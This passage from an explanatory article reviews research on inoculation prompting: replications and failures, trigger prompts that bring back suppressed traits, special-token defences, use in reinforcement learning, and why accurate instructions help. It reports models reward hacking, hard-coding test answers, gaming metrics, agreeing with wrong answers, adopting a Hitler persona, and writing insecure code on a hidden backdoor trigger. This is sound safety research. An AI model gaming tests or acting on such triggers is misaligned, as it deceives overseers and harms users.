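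In the table, even the unrelated instruction lowers the wanted skill from 80 to 68, because less of what the model learns carries over to prompts without it. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, found such an effect in real training, where any fixed prompt could keep traits from appearing when the prompt was absent. Rephrasing the instruction from example to example restored the wanted trait but also brought back some of the unwanted one. Part of the apparent benefit of inoculation may therefore come from the change of prompt, although the placebo results show that the instruction's meaning also matters.

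### Replications and failures

*Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* tested three 6.9-billion-parameter base models. A strong inoculation instruction reduced emergent misalignment from 6.6–7.3 per cent to 0.2–0.3 per cent. Such instructions also worked better than placebos.

In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) found that after plain inoculation, the unwanted trait could still appear under prompts that did not ask for it, and the wanted trait could weaken. In their data, 5 per cent of the examples were clean, meaning they showed only the wanted trait. Their stratified version gives these clean examples varied ordinary prompts, repeats them until they make up a quarter of training, and adds the inoculation instruction to everything else. Across six combinations of models and traits, it reduced the unwanted trait and preserved more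 of the wanted one than plain inoculation did. Repeating the clean examples with the inoculation instruction attached worked less well, so part of the gain came from the ordinary prompts.

*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) tested the stratified version on recent models, using tasks that included three from Wichers and colleagues. The table shows how strongly the unwanted trait appeared without and with inoculation when the test prompt did not ask for it, as a percentage of answers or a score out of 100.

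| Unwanted trait | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-4-31B | OLMo-3.1-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming a stated metric (score) | 78.4 → 16.9 | 80.7 → 17.7 | 44.2 → 31.3 |
| Hard-coding test answers (%) | 96.3 → 4.9 | 98.5 → 5.3 | 87.1 → 5.7 |
| Agreeing with a wrong answer (%) | 29.8 → 17.7 | – | 14.9 → 14.7 |
| Harassment (score) | 24.7 → 18.2 | 22.8 → 19.5 | 8.8 → 20.3 |

The method nearly eliminated hard-coding but had little effect on agreement in OLMo, whose harassment score more than doubled. The clean examples may account for some of the improvements, so these figures do not measure the effect of the instruction alone.

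Agreement with users is a difficult case because a model that stops endorsing a wrong answer should also give the right one. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* rebuilt the divisor task to prevent shortcuts and tried 16 instructions in two positions. Placing the instructions after the user's message lowered agreement by an average of 20.9 points, but the models corrected the user's mistake in fewer than 0.6 per cent of responses. They mostly refused, gave no usable answer, or appeared to disagree while keeping the mistake.

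### Prompts that bring the trait back

A model inoculated against a trait can still show it when given the right prompt. Tan and colleagues found that "You are evil" easily brought out misalignment in models inoculated against it. "You write secure code" also did so to some degree, even though it describes the opposite of what the models had learned.

Dubiński and colleagues found a more extreme case when they trained models on data in which some answers matched Adolf Hitler's biography. Without inoculation, the models gave Hitler as their name 31 per cent of the time. Adding "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" to the training prompts reduced this to 1 per cent or less in seven of ten models. With that sentence in the test prompt as well, the rate was close to 100 per cent. "When roleplaying, be funny!" and "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also triggered the persona,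 though rates varied widely between training runs.

Similar wording is only a rough guide to which prompts will elicit misaligned answers. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, trained Qwen2.5 models on five sets of harmful advice with the "malicious, evil assistant" instruction. The 7-billion-parameter models gave misaligned answers 1.2 per cent of the time with no system prompt and 48.1 per cent with the training instruction. Across many test prompts, misalignment had a rank correlation of 0.67 with how closely the prompt's text resembled the instruction, and 0.89 with how closely the model's internal activations resembled those in training. Comparing activations could therefore help developers look for risky prompts, but the correlation does not show that the activations cause the behaviour.

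One response is to use an instruction that users cannot type. Africa and Holmes trained a new token to stand for the unwanted trait, used it as the whole inoculation instruction, and removed the token before deployment. After stratified inoculation in English against dangerous sports advice, Qwen gave misaligned answers 32 per cent of the time when a user typed the training instruction. When training used the special token instead, the figure was 0.1 per cent. The trait remained in the model, and an attacker with access to the weights could partly recover it in Gemma and OLMo. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), which used a special token at an earlier stage of training, found that replacing the token with English synonyms often still produced misaligned behaviour.

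### Use in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, so changing the instruction can change the responses it is trained on. A request for hacks may also make the model discover them sooner. Results from reinforcement learning therefore show whether inoculation is useful, but they less cleanly separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the responses.

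According to Dubiński and colleagues, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that inoculation prompting reduced emergent misalignment from reward hacking by 75 to 90 per cent. Africa and Holmes report that Anthropic has used the method in some high-risk training of Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two Qwen models hacked almost every problem during training with an inoculation instruction, but almost none after the instruction was removed.

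Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 coding problems with faulty tests. Models that learned to hack became more misaligned, but those told during training that hacking was acceptable scored about the same as models that never learned to hack. The researchers also tried teaching the model beforehand that hacking was acceptable, using about 56,000 synthetic documents. It then described hacking favourably, but after reinforcement learning its misalignment scores were 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that learned to hack without being told it was acceptable. At least in this experiment, the explanation helped only when it was in the prompt alongside the response. Jose and Stastny also cite a study by Golechha and colleagues that found no measurable benefit from inoculation in the models it tested.

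Mallen, who co-wrote the study by Wichers and colleagues, notes that general instructions worked well in Anthropic's reinforcement learning, while fine-tuning on fixed responses needed specific ones. The reason may be that a model's own response is already likely given the instruction that produced it, even if that instruction is vague. Dubiński and colleagues tested part of this idea by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on deliberately wrong trivia answers. When the test prompt included the training instruction, misalignment was 11.6 per cent if GPT-4.1 had written the answers itself and 21.6 per cent if another model had. They did not find this advantage in every model they tried.

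### What an accurate instruction changes

Accurately explaining why a response looks the way it does can narrow what a model learns from it. The teacher's request explained the insecure code, and the statement about ambiance described a real pattern in the restaurant data. Wichers and colleagues found that stating this pattern worked better than telling the model to give higher scores to reviews that mention ambiance, and that naming the wrong category, such as food, worked much worse.

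Tan and colleagues found a similar benefit from accuracy with poisoned data, in which a hidden trigger in the prompt led to insecure code. An instruction that called the assistant malicious gave little protection, but one that said it behaved unusually only when the prompt contained an unusual token worked well, even without naming the token. In the Hitler experiment, a more accurate instruction, which asked for the answers a well-known twentieth-century person might have given, suppressed the persona in every training run, and only very similar prompts brought it back. Dubiński and colleagues caution that comparing two instructions cannot establish a general rule.

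An instruction has to make the feature that would otherwise carry over more predictable to the model, but it does not have to be literally true. The "malicious, evil assistant" instruction reduced the misalignment caused by training on unpopular tastes, even though liking out-of-tune recorder solos is not malicious. Tan and colleagues also trained GPT-4.1 on lists of numbers written by a model that had been told to love owls, and GPT-4.1 then named the owl as its favourite animal 25 per cent of the time, up from 10 per cent. Adding the instruction "You hate owls" during training prevented the increase, while "You love birds" did not.

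Mismatches between instruction and response also differ in how much harm they do. Dymkiewicz and colleagues kept the prompts fixed and swapped some of the responses. Pairing requests for an unwanted trait with responses that lacked it had little effect on how often the trait appeared under other prompts. Pairing ordinary prompts with responses that showed the trait made it appear much more often, because those examples taught the model to show it without being asked.

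If a training response contains a hack, refining its instruction into a clean request for a general solution improves the wording but makes the pair less accurate, and the model may learn to hack by default. A developer who cannot replace the response may do better with an instruction that openly asks for the hack.
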